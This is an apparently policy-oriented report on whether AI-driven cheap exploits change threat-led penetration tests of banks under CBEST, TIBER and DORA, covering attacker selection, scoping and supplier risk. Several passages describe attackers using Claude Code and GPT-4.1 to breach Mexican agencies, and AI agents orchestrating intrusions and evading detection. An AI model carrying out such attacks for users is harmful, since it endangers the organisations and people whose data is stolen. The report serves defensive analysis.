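The areas are so broad that almost any successful attack would produce a finding in one of them, so their return each year proves little. Narrower findings that recur are better evidence. Testers found passwords left in accessible places in all three years, and the 2024 and 2025 editions both describe badly tuned detection software on staff computers and servers. The editions are so alike that American Banker's article on the 2025 results quotes several lines that also appear in the 2024 edition. But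 each edition covers the firms tested in that cycle, so the repetition doesn't show that any particular bank ignored its results.

Unpatched systems, the finding most relevant to cheap exploits, are listed among the common gaps for 2024 and 2025 but not for 2023. This could be a real change or just different wording, and there is no way to tell which without a count of the firms affected.

The 2023 edition is also the only one of the three to give examples of good defence alongside the gaps. Firms that had configured their basic infrastructure securely disrupted the simpler attacks by less skilled simulated attackers. Some blue teams could remove an attacker before any important business service suffered. The later editions list mainly weaknesses, so reading them alone might wrongly suggest that red teams always win.

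### Tests in the rest of Europe

Results from TIBER tests are harder to find. The *TIBER Short Read*, from the Dutch and German central banks, explains that firms may choose to share their findings anonymously within a trusted community of participants. As with CBEST, firms do not pass or fail, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025).

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, reports some general lessons from its tests in *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026). Security is persistently high, especially in systems exposed to the internet, but not always as high behind the outer defences, where an attacker may be able to gain more access rights or move between systems. Firms spend heavily on security technology but do not always adapt it to their own systems, which weakens detection and can create a false sense of security. Testers also used email, text messages and phone calls to deceive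 staff, and the Bank says such attacks can be very hard to detect.

Two of the Norwegian lessons do not appear in the British digests. Firms with fragmented IT tend to be less secure than firms with centralised systems. Many firms also rely on the same security software and security companies, so an attack on one provider could leave several customers waiting for help at once.

The Norwegian results suggest that banks are strongest where an outsider would need an exploit to get in. But even fully patched internet-facing systems can be compromised with a zero-day. If AI makes zero-days in these systems cheaper, attackers can more easily get past the layer that has held up best and reach the one that testers find weak.

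Few results from tests under DORA have been published. Norway's supervisor named the first firms to be tested in spring 2026, and Norges Bank was still planning their tests in May. MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026), an article in a German trade magazine, reports that detection was the biggest gap in three of four early tests. It draws on industry round tables and names none of the banks. These tests probably began under the older TIBER arrangements, because the intelligence work and the minimum attack phase together take about 16 weeks, and a bank notified in January could hardly have had a closing report by April.

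PwC Luxembourg's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing* describes similar lessons from tests around Europe, including gaps in monitoring, logs scattered over several systems and unclear rules for escalating an alert. PwC gives no figures and has a commercial interest in such tests because it has its own red team. Still, in all these accounts defenders have trouble noticing an intruder, which would help one who bought a cheap exploit as much as one who sent a phishing email.

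None of them gives much detail on how hard it was to get in. Marko Buuri of the Bank of Finland gave one reason in *DORA and TLPT testing*, a lecture to students in March 2026 (Buuri, 2026). Testers commonly start from an "assumed breach", a foothold provided by the control team, because breaking in is noisy and could expose the test. Buuri also said that red teams commonly underestimate how mature a bank's controls are and trust off-the-shelf tools that the blue team is likely to detect. That fits the Norwegian picture of a strong outer layer.

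### How real breaches begin

The American telecoms company Verizon collects data on breaches each year from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches not caused by employees' errors or misuse, and by using stolen credentials, such as passwords, in 13%. Vulnerabilities accounted for 20% a year earlier, according to Security Point Break's *Verizon 2026 DBIR biggest security shifts* (2026). Stolen credentials had ranked first in all 18 earlier editions.

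Part of the fall in credential theft comes from Verizon now counting pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, as a separate way in. Stolen credentials, phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) together account for 35%, slightly more than vulnerabilities. American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026) notes that stolen credentials also played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

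Despite that headline, finance differs from the average:

| Way in | All industries | Finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 22% |
| Phishing | 16% | 20% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 15% |

Verizon's finance figures come from 1,300 breaches, too few for a two-point gap between vulnerabilities and phishing to show which is more common. Phishing and stolen credentials together account for 35% of the sector's breaches, well ahead of vulnerabilities, so the ways into financial firms look fairly similar to those the Bank of England describes. The sector also includes small lenders and brokers, whereas CBEST and DORA tests concentrate on the largest firms.

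The rise in exploited flaws probably had little to do with AI finding new ones. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI flaw-finding, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Verizon blames slow patching. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38% the year before. According to American Banker, Verizon also holds AI partly responsible, because it helps less-skilled attackers exploit known flaws faster. Consistent with this, most of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon studied used well-known methods, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved uncommon ones.

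American Banker gives the example of Marquis Software Solutions, which supplies marketing and compliance services to financial institutions. In 2025 attackers broke into the company through an unpatched firewall flaw and stole data on about 824,000 customers of 80 banks and credit unions. They did not need to breach any bank's own defences or use a new exploit.

A breach in Mexico is closer to what regulators now worry about. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to help them break into nine federal and state government agencies. They took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* (2026). Gambit Security, the Israeli company that investigated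 the breach, attributed it to a small group of people. Early reports counted at least ten agencies, including a financial institution, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026).

Gambit's account suggests that standard security controls could have closed many of the holes. The attack also predates Claude Mythos Preview and the other models whose exploit-building caused alarm in spring 2026. AI seems to have let a few people do work that would once have needed a larger team, mostly against ordinary weaknesses. Large banks should have fewer of these weaknesses, but the CBEST findings show that they still have some.

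Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives two more examples in its comments on the 2025 CBEST results. Scattered Spider, a criminal group, talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords. Volt Typhoon, which targets critical infrastructure in the United States, got in by exploiting vulnerabilities and then relied on valid accounts to stay. Although the two groups' entry routes would be classified differently, both ended up inside with a working login, and from then on a blue team would have faced much the same problem.

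### Do cheap exploits change much?

If a red team can already reach a bank's payment system with a phishing email and a password from a spreadsheet, cheaper exploits may add little to the risk. Such a bank would do better to fix its passwords than to worry about zero-days. The recurring CBEST findings and the Mexican breach support this argument, which also explains why regulators keep recommending basic security measures.

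The argument depends on the red team usually succeeding, and the Bank of England does not say how often it does. Even a red team that did succeed would have had no reason to try an exploit after the phishing email worked. The lack of exploits in the results therefore shows only that testers could do without them, not whether exploits would also have worked. If a bank responds to its results by training its helpdesk, removing the stored passwords and adding multi-factor authentication everywhere, attackers will look for another way in, and exploits are the one that AI has made cheaper.

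The opposite worry is that tests underrate exploits, which have become the most common way into organisations. A red team has about three months and a limited budget, which leaves little time to find and develop a zero-day. If the team starts with a foothold, it doesn't test the outer defences at all. After such a test, a bank could have a list of internal weaknesses but not know whether someone with a frontier model could get through its firewall.

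But Verizon's 31% is a weak basis for this worry, because it is a share of successful breaches, not the chance that an exploit will work against a given bank. Criminals often look for any organisation with a particular flaw and break into the ones they find, whereas a red team has a single target, which may have patched everything. Verizon's figure for finance is also lower, and its data end before the AI models that prompted the concern were released.

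On this evidence, cheap exploits probably matter most at entry and much less afterwards. What testers find inside a bank remains useful however the attacker got in, because a stored password helps an intruder who used a zero-day as much as any other. A red team's failure to break in from the internet is much less reassuring. It shows that a few skilled people could not do it in the time they had, but an attacker with a frontier model may be able to make far more attempts.

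### What data would settle the question

Authorities already hold much of what they would need. In its *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test summaries, the ECB asks firms to include the main points of the red and blue teams' reports and the root causes of successful attacks. From these summaries, supervisors could count how often testers tried each way in, how often it worked and how often the control team let them skip it. They would also need to know whether each exploit used a known flaw, how long a patch had been available, and whether the testers had AI tools.

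Comparing tests from before and after April 2026 would then be informative. If red teams with frontier models regularly got through internet-facing systems that had stopped earlier teams, the older tests understated the threat from exploits. If they still got in mainly through staff and suppliers, or needed a foothold, cheap exploits would have changed less than the benchmarks suggest.

One country's tests would be too few to show a trend. If testers got in through exploits in two of 13 CBEST assessments one year and five of 13 the next, the difference could easily be chance. Norway expects to test only its 15 to 20 largest firms, normally once every three years. Authorities would have to pool results across borders, which the common TIBER-EU format makes easier. They would learn little about any one bank from a total drawn from a hundred tests.

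Verizon's next edition should also be more useful. If it keeps to the same calendar, it will cover November 2025 to October 2026, including roughly the first six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A further rise in finance's 22% would be a warning, although the figure would still cover only successful attacks.

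## Choosing which attackers to imitate

A red team has time to imitate only a few attackers. The threat intelligence provider does most of the work of choosing them, ranking attackers by how much they want to harm the bank and how capable they are of doing it. Capability has always depended partly on having the rare skills for an advanced attack and the months needed to use them. If AI makes some of those skills widely available, a ranking that assumes the old limits could leave out attackers who have become dangerous.

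### From the general threat picture to a shortlist

In some countries the testing authority supplies a "generic threat landscape", a report on the criminals and foreign states that threaten the national financial sector. The European Commission lets the intelligence provider use this report as a starting point. Where no such report exists, the provider must compile the general picture itself, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025).

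The provider then asks what would make this firm a target. Leaked passwords and exposed software show how an attacker might get in, but not who would want to. The ECB therefore wants the firm to describe its business to the provider, including clients who might interest foreign intelligence agencies, possible mergers, the countries it operates in or buys IT support from, and investments that could draw it into a political dispute.

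With this information, the provider ranks attackers by intent and capability and matches each one to the critical functions it might attack. The ECB gives a sample table with two criminal groups and a state attacker. Both groups threaten the bank's asset management, payments and store of personal data because they could make money from all three. The state attacker wants confidential information from asset management and personal data to monitor its opponents, but the table lists no motive for it to attack payments. The provider must support its judgements with evidence and explain why it has excluded other attackers. Norges Bank similarly asks for a longlist of attackers, with a reason for including each one, in its *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance*.

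The provider uses the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of techniques to work out how each attacker would operate. It drafts outline scenarios, usually at least six, which together must target every critical function in the scope. The provider, the control team, the testers and the authority's test manager meet to discuss them, and the leader of the control team picks at least three. The leader has to consider the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views, whether the testers think they can carry out each scenario, and the firm's size and risk profile. The ECB also suggests considering how advanced each attacker is and how much noise each scenario would make, since noise can affect the order in which the testers run them. The provider then writes up each chosen scenario in full, with a story and a detailed attack path.

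### Where the attacker's costs come in

The cost of an attack affects the choice of attackers through the capability rating, although neither the EU rules nor the Bank of England's digest of CBEST results puts a price on an attack. A group without the people to develop an exploit, or the months to spend on one bank, tends to get a lower rating than a state agency that has both. The European Commission requires the threat-led scenarios to portray the attackers with the "highest threat severity scores", so a low rating can keep a group out of the test.

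The regulation doesn't define those scores or set a scale for them, so two providers could rate the same group differently. Published scales exist elsewhere. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, assesses threats to those institutions using its *Cyber Threat Intelligence framework*, which has sections on attacker levels and scoring.

Providers infer much of an attacker's capability from its past attacks. The ECB explains that a group's past campaigns show how it usually gains access and can help defenders predict its next attack. This made sense when capability changed slowly, because a criminal group that wanted to write its own exploits had to find and recruit someone with that rare skill. A group that can rent the skill by the month may become much more capable between one intelligence report and the next.

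The Bank of England is more explicit about attackers' resources. It describes highly capable attackers as having exceptional expertise, substantial resources and strategic aims, and says they often include states and sophisticated criminal groups. It lists zero-day exploits, custom malware and "AI-driven automation" among their techniques. CBEST scenarios must be "plausible and severe" for the firm's important business services. In the 2025 tests, the attackers that providers chose most often included highly capable states, organised criminal groups and malicious insiders.

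AI-driven automation no longer belongs on that list. The Bank last updated its digest in January 2026, while attackers were using commercial AI products to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, which investigated that breach, estimated that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity, according to Crisanto and colleagues. An entry-level subscription to Claude Code costs about $20 a month. For now, zero-days are a better sign of an attacker with resources, because developers restrict their strongest models and the open-weight Kimi K3 could not build the hardest exploits.

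The time testers need also affects which scenarios they choose. They had about three months for the whole attack, and finding a new zero-day could take a specialist months, so a scenario that relied on one would probably have seemed infeasible. Testers with a frontier model might now accept it. AI could therefore widen the range of scenarios that a red team can carry out, as well as the range of attackers worth imitating.

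### A larger pool of attackers

In July 2026 the ESRB argued that AI substantially lowers the threshold for being a "qualified threat" to a financial institution, which significantly increases the number of potential attackers. It expects attackers to hand the most technical and labour-intensive parts of an operation to AI.

The ESRB also says the financial system had stayed safe until now because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and because advanced or coordinated attacks took a lot of time and money. Most incidents therefore affected one institution at a time. If attacks become cheaper and easier to coordinate, several could succeed in the same period, even if the attackers are unconnected.

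This argument is based on what the models can do, and the ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on their use in real attacks. It also depends on who can get the models. When the ESRB finished collecting its data on 1 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their strongest cyber models. Open-weight models lag behind the strongest models, so the pool of capable attackers probably grows some months after each advance at the leading labs.

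A larger pool of attackers doesn't necessarily require more scenarios. If twenty criminal groups would all attack a bank's payments in the same way, one good imitation covers them all. The number of groups matters more if they want different things or attack at the same time. The EU rules already let testers run scenarios simultaneously. Part of the red team could imitate a noisy criminal group while another part quietly imitates a state, and the control team could see whether the first distracted the blue team from the second.

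### Intelligence describes past attacks

A provider can report only on attacks that someone has noticed. MITRE ATT&CK has the same limit because its editors compile it from real-world observations. They can add a new technique only after an attacker has used it and a defender has spotted it.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) shows how well the catalogue describes attackers who use AI. The company examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, extracted the methods from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observed actions, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the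 catalogue's tactics.

The most common tactic was interfering with a target's defences to avoid detection. The next was preparing for an attack, for example by setting up phishing infrastructure. Tactics from the later stages of an attack appeared less often, but Anthropic saw attackers increasingly use AI after breaking into a system.

Anthropic also rated the people behind the accounts by risk. Crisanto and colleagues report that it classed 33% as medium- or high-risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. They attribute the rise to new AI capabilities that made sophisticated attacks easier to launch, which is probably part of the explanation. But the accounts are only a subset of those Anthropic banned, and Anthropic did the rating itself. The share could also have risen because its investigators got better at finding serious attackers, or because safeguards discouraged amateurs.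 A ban also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or that the target was a bank. The data end just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they don't cover what attackers have done with models of that strength.

Anthropic also concluded that orchestration, which means having an AI agent run a sequence of steps and decide what to do next, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. This is more useful for writing scenarios than the study's other main finding. In one case, Claude Code executed commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and people intervened only at a few key moments. The catalogue has entries for the individual techniques but none for an agent that conducts the whole attack or picks its own targets.

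In a threat-led test, this gap could make two very different attackers look the same. Suppose both steal passwords and use them to move to other machines, but one works by hand on one machine at a time while the other has agents working on hundreds. The intelligence report would list the same techniques for both, and the red team might imitate them in the same way, even though the blue team would have far less time to respond to the second. In the Mexican breach, AI let a single operator process data from hundreds of servers, work that would normally have needed a team of analysts.

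Providers don't have to wait for MITRE to revise the catalogue. The ECB already asks for a written account of each chosen scenario in addition to the technique references. That account could include how many machines the attacker works on at once, how quickly it moves, and which decisions it leaves to an agent. The ECB also tells providers to look beyond historical data, predict where an attacker will go next, and consider how quickly it adapts.

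### An example of the rating

To see the effect on the ranking, suppose a provider marks five potential attackers of a bank's payment system out of five for intent and out of five for capability, then multiplies the two marks. The marks are illustrative, and the rules prescribe no such formula. The capability mark is the average of two others, one for breaking in and one for finishing the job, which covers staying hidden and knowing how to use the payment system.

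The state attacker gets five for both breaking in and finishing the job. The large criminal group gets three for both, the small criminal group two, and the hacktivists (hackers with political motives) one. The insider gets five for breaking in, since an employee already has access, and three for finishing the job. The table compares the resulting scores with two possible effects of AI. In the first, every attacker becomes as good as the state at breaking in but gets no better at finishing the job. In the second, all attackers are equally capable.

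| Attacker | Intent | Score under the old rating | If AI equalises breaking in | If AI equalises all capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attacker | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Large criminal group | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Malicious insider | 3 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Small criminal group | 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Hacktivists | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

Under the old rating, the state attacker, the large criminal group and the insider have the three highest scores, and the small criminal group misses the shortlist. If AI makes all the attackers equally good at breaking in, the large group ties with the state and the small group moves into third place. If AI makes them equal in every capability, only intent affects the ranking, and both criminal groups rank above the state.

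The insider drops out of the top three in both cases, although AI has not made insiders less dangerous. A provider that simply updated its scores could therefore weaken the test. The Bank of England ranks insiders, compromised suppliers and social engineering among the most frequent themes in its 2025 scenarios. The EU rules require at least three scenarios, so a bank could add a fourth, but it would need more testing time or have to give each scenario less of its testers' time.

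The criminal scenario changes as well. Under the old rating, the large group might send a phishing email, steal a password, use well-known tools to reach the payment system and make fraudulent transfers. With AI, it might instead exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system and try several routes through the network at once. It would still want to take the money quickly, while the state attacker might prefer to stay hidden for months, so the two scenarios would test different things even if the attackers had identical tools. Criminals were already fast before the latest models. In 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to others on the network, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Crisanto and colleagues.

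The middle case probably describes late 2026 better than the last one does. Crisanto and colleagues note that attackers still have to choose their targets, keep their access and avoid detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at evasion than its predecessor. Anthropic's data are a reason for some caution, because its banned users most often turned to AI to avoid detection, but the figures count attempts and don't show how often they worked. A rating with separate marks for breaking in and for staying hidden would at least let a provider update one without assuming that the other had changed.

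### Scenarios that authorities have suggested

The ESRB has published three hypothetical scenarios involving frontier models, ordered by severity. It assigns them no probabilities and offers them as a way to discuss how AI could harm the financial system.

| Scenario | Attackers | Aim | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of trust | Organised criminals, and state-linked attackers seeking profit | Theft, large transfers, ransomware | Small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms, crypto-asset firms |
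| Strategic intelligence gathering | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | Espionage and long-term advantage | Large EU banks and financial authorities |
| Coordinated disruption | States with second-tier cyber capability, and attackers linked to them | Disruption and loss of public confidence | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and systemically important institutions |

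In the ESRB's first scenario, criminals avoid the strongest targets and attack firms with weak security and money that is easy to move. Customers of small banks respond by moving their deposits to large ones. Most of the victims are too small to require a threat-led test under DORA. The ESRB's scenarios thus include a larger pool of attackers, but the first is not a criminal group breaking into a large bank, the case that the new ratings would rank highest.

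The second scenario would be the easiest to turn into a threat-led test. In it, intelligence services establish themselves in most large EU banks within three months, about as long as the minimum attack phase under DORA. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise. A red team could imitate this by spending twelve weeks trying to gain and keep several footholds. Its success would depend largely on whether the blue team investigates small irregularities.

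The third scenario is too large for a test of one firm. A state uses a frontier model to prepare simultaneous attacks on several market infrastructures, alongside a disinformation campaign, then leaks the model so that criminals and hacktivists can join in. Intelligence services know the state has the model but wrongly conclude that it will mainly attack the defence industry, energy and water. A provider that ranked attackers by the best available intelligence would likewise have given that state a low mark for intent. A red team could still test one part of the scenario by trying to gain enough access to stop a clearing house's services.

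In a June 2026 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier models allow attacks at machine speed and scale. It also encouraged them to include AI-driven scenarios in their operational resilience programmes, because successful breaches may become more likely, as Crisanto and colleagues report. These programmes cover how a bank keeps its services running and recovers from disruption, so a bank could follow the advice by running a tabletop exercise, without changing the attackers its red team imitates.

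Claudia Buch, the ECB's head of banking supervision, suggests several exercises in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter to the chief executives of the largest banks. They cover high-speed, high-volume attacks, broad compromise through zero-days, ransomware or destructive attacks, and disruption of a supplier or cloud service. She presents them as a way to check preparedness and does not mention threat-led tests.

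Some of these attacks would be easier for a red team to imitate than others. The control team could simulate a broad zero-day compromise by giving the testers access to several systems at once, so nobody would have to find a real zero-day. A high-volume attack is harder to reproduce on live systems because testers must not deliberately interrupt a critical function. Destructive attacks have the same problem, so a bank would probably have to rehearse their final stage on paper or on a copy of its systems.

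### The case for staying with observed attackers

The ECB has good reason to keep scenarios close to the evidence. Its TIBER-EU framework, like CBEST, tells providers to concentrate on realistic attacks, which helps the red team justify its approach. Otherwise, a provider could invent an attacker who has unlimited zero-days and never makes a mistake. Such an attacker would get into any bank, so the bank would learn little about which defences to improve, and its managers could dismiss the findings as unrealistic with some justification.

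The AI-assisted attacks that Verizon and Gambit studied support this caution, because they relied mostly on familiar methods and ordinary weaknesses. Testing time is also limited, and if testers spend four weeks on a speculative AI attack, they have less time for the helpdesk calls and stored passwords that keep appearing in the CBEST results.

But evidence about an attacker's motives stays useful for longer than evidence about its tools. A criminal group that has stolen from payment systems for years will probably keep trying. Its lack of an exploit developer last year is a much weaker guide to what it can do next year. A provider could therefore choose only attackers with a documented history of targeting similar firms, and assume that they can use any AI tool that the public can buy or download. The scenario would still portray a real group with a known motive, and the testers would have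 a clear limit on the capabilities they could assume.

The EU rules allow a provider to imitate a criminal group that uses AI agents. Anthropic and Gambit have already documented such attacks, so the provider can portray the group in an ordinary threat-led scenario. It can then save "scenario X", the ECB's name for the one scenario that may depart from the threat intelligence, for something with less evidence behind it, such as a broad zero-day compromise.

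Scenario X can also help when a new model appears during a test. If the bank did not select a Scenario X at the start, the testers, the control team and the test manager can agree to convert one of the chosen scenarios into one during the attack phase. The intelligence provider must also remain available throughout that phase to supply more information if the control team asks. A bank that began its test in March 2026 could have used these rules after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, without restarting the test.

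## Which systems and suppliers a test covers

A bank settles the scope of a threat-led test before anyone chooses which attackers to imitate. Under DORA, the threat intelligence provider begins its analysis only after the authority has approved the scope, so every scenario has to fit the bank's existing list of functions. That order works well for simulating an attacker with the resources to target only a few systems.

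### From functions to flags

Article 26 of DORA requires each test to cover several or all of a firm's critical functions. The firm identifies the live systems behind each function, then sets the red team's flags in those systems. If a bank puts customer payments in scope, for example, the systems might include the software that processes payments, the database of customers' standing instructions and the connection to the settlement network. One flag might be the ability to alter a payment before it leaves the bank, and another the ability to shut down the processing software. The European Commission requires the firm to state whether each flag concerns confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability.

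The Commission gives firms seven criteria for choosing the functions:

- the function's importance to the financial sector
- its importance to the firm's daily business
- how easily something else could replace it
- its connections with other functions
- its location
- how far other firms depend on it
- any threat intelligence about it

A function's symbolic or political status can matter too. Most of these criteria measure the damage a failure would cause, but none measures how easily an attacker could get into the systems behind the function. A bank could therefore follow them all and still leave out its most exposed systems.

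After the firm's management body approves the scope document, the authority approves it if it is complete and would produce an effective test. During the attack, the leader of the control team and the authority's test managers can still change the target systems, the flags and the scope. The firm must later explain in its summary report why it included or excluded each function.

Testers also need authorisation to enter systems outside the scope. This protects the firm, but it can close off a route that a real attacker would use. For example, the intelligence provider might find an old web server left over from a marketing campaign. The scope document doesn't list the server because it supports no critical function, yet it may sit on the same network as important machines. Testers would probably need the agreement of the control team and the test managers before touching it.

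### What the scope assumes about cost

Testing only a few critical functions makes sense if attackers also have to focus on a few targets. According to the ESRB, finding critical vulnerabilities in commercial software used to be fairly rare, slow and dependent on highly skilled specialists. Financial firms could therefore rank vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of exploitation and probable impact, and fix the worst first. Limiting a test to a few functions follows much the same reasoning.

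The ESRB expects attackers with frontier models to combine minor flaws and find routes that people have overlooked. If they do, a firm that repairs its most severe flaws first would leave open the ones these attackers need. Fifty minor flaws form 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered sequences of three. Almost all of these would be useless to an attacker, and no human team would work through them for one bank, but an attacker who pays only for computing might.

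The cost of attacking every system depends on which price estimate is right. Suppose a bank has 200 internet-facing systems and an attacker runs a model once against each. At the UK AI Security Institute's price of about $85 for a long run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, the attacker would spend about $17,000. At the BIS researchers' estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 for a run with Mythos Preview, the total would be $1 million to $2 million, which a state could easily afford but a small criminal group probably could not. The attacker could reduce either total by scanning all 200 systems with ordinary software and using the model only on the promising ones.

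The yearly tests that DORA requires for every system supporting a critical function only partly make up for the narrow scope of threat-led tests. They can be simple scans, and they often examine one system in isolation, so they can miss flaws that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The threat-led test is the compulsory exercise in which testers try to combine flaws, and it covers only the functions on the list. The yearly requirement also leaves out the old marketing server, although a sensible bank would scan it anyway.

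In the letter to chief executives, the ECB's Buch told banks to give priority to repairing perimeter technology and internet-facing systems, including third-party software and open-source components (freely available code that software makers build into their products). Cloud and in-house systems can follow, with particular attention to critical internal systems and security infrastructure. The letter covers repairs, so it doesn't contradict DORA's rules on which systems to test. But a bank that followed both would repair its systems in order of exposure and test them in order of importance.

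A test could take account of both without covering more functions. The flags would stay in the critical functions, while the authority and the control team would authorise the testers in advance to start from any internet-facing system the bank owns. Testers would then find out whether they could reach a critical function from the forgotten server. This would be most useful at banks with poorly separated networks, a weakness the Bank of England reported in all three of its digests from 2023 to 2025.

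### Systems that a supplier runs

Some of the systems behind a critical function belong to a supplier, such as a cloud company. Some of the supplier's staff can join the control team, while those who defend the systems count as part of the blue team and must not know about the test. Testers may not destroy the bank's or the supplier's equipment without authorisation. Buch reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced IT services.

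A large supplier's machines also serve customers outside finance, and a test that goes wrong could harm them. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, therefore allows pooled tests, in which an external tester attacks the supplier in one exercise for several financial firms. A pooled test is an option when the supplier's participation in an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm its services to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of their data. The firm and the supplier can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire the tester and one designated firm will direct the test.

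Under the Commission's standard, when a firm intends to hold a pooled test, its authority contacts the other firms' authorities and assesses with them whether the test is feasible and suitable. The authorities choose the designated firm, taking into account the services the supplier provides to each participant, and that firm's authority normally leads. Every firm assesses its own risks, and the designated firm also assesses the risks of involving several firms at once. The scenarios still target the firms' own critical functions, but at least one must include the supplier's underlying systems.

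Pooling may save less work than expected because each firm must still go through every step of the process, from the project plan to the remediation plan, unless the lead authority decides otherwise.

The Commission treats a banking group's own IT company differently. Firms in one group that share systems or the group's IT company can undergo a joint test. The authorities must prefer a joint test to separate ones if it would reduce costs without weakening the testing.

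No such preference applies to outside suppliers. A pooled test requires a firm to propose it and the supplier to sign the agreement. Its legal ground is possible harm to the supplier's other customers, regardless of how many banks rely on the supplier. A company that serves half the sector could therefore go without a pooled test because no bank organised one. It might still appear in individual banks' tests, each concentrating on the services that bank uses.

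Authorities can tell how often pooled tests happen, because the attestation names any other firms and suppliers that took part. The Commission doesn't require authorities to publish this information.

### Critical suppliers under direct oversight

Regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Under DORA, European supervisors keep a list of suppliers they consider critical. The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but supervisors may still have limited control over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

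The UK has its own regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only once its designation comes into force, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026.

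The Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This second group is more specialised. BlackRock, for example, supplies investment management software to other financial institutions, and Form3 provides payment technology. The law does not limit the number of designations, but the government expects the total to stay small. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole system, and financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

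Designated suppliers must send the regulators an annual self-assessment with evidence that they comply, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. A self-assessment can show whether a supplier has a recovery plan or checks its own suppliers, but it is a poor way to find out whether the supplier's security staff would notice an intruder, because a supplier cannot report an intrusion it has missed.

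In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers under the regime by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first nine critical third parties include three of the largest cloud companies but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. That leaves a gap if banks come to rely on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws.

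Smaller suppliers matter too. Marquis Software Solutions sold marketing and compliance services, and its 2025 breach exposed data on customers of 80 American banks and credit unions. A company like that would be unlikely to be designated, and a bank that chose its scope by critical function would probably leave it out as well.

### Software that many banks share

Even if every large bank underwent a perfect test, the authorities could still underestimate the danger to the financial system, because some of that danger comes from what the banks have in common.

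Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, one bank is breached a year on average, and the chance that ten or more are breached in the same year is roughly one in 90 million. If the whole risk instead comes from one product that all 20 use, and a flaw in it would let attackers into every bank, the average is the same, but there is a 5% chance each year that all 20 are breached together. A test of any single bank would give the same result in both cases.

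Real cases fall between these extremes, since banks run different versions of a product and patch them at different times. The ESRB thinks the danger is substantial. Banks' technology is often the same or similar, so a flaw in a widely used product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. A flaw in a supplier's technology or an open-source library could do the same, and the number of firms affected would depend on the market share of that supplier or library. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to show how far such a disruption can reach. A faulty update to one company's security software, with no attacker involved, cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

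A red team may well find a shared flaw during a test, but its report would describe the flaw as a weakness of the tested bank, and the remediation plan would cover only that bank. The Commission expects authorities' test teams to collect lessons from earlier tests, so those teams are probably best placed to notice when the same product turns up repeatedly. But with three years between a bank's tests, the second case could come long after the first.

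DORA gives authorities another way to look for shared weaknesses by requiring firms to keep a register of their arrangements with IT suppliers. The ESRB expects the register to help, but notes that it may not fully capture dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components, and that some firms are exempt from keeping one. A bank might record the company that sold it a payment program without knowing which software libraries the program contains. An authority that learned of a dangerous flaw in one of those libraries could not rely on the register to find every bank affected.

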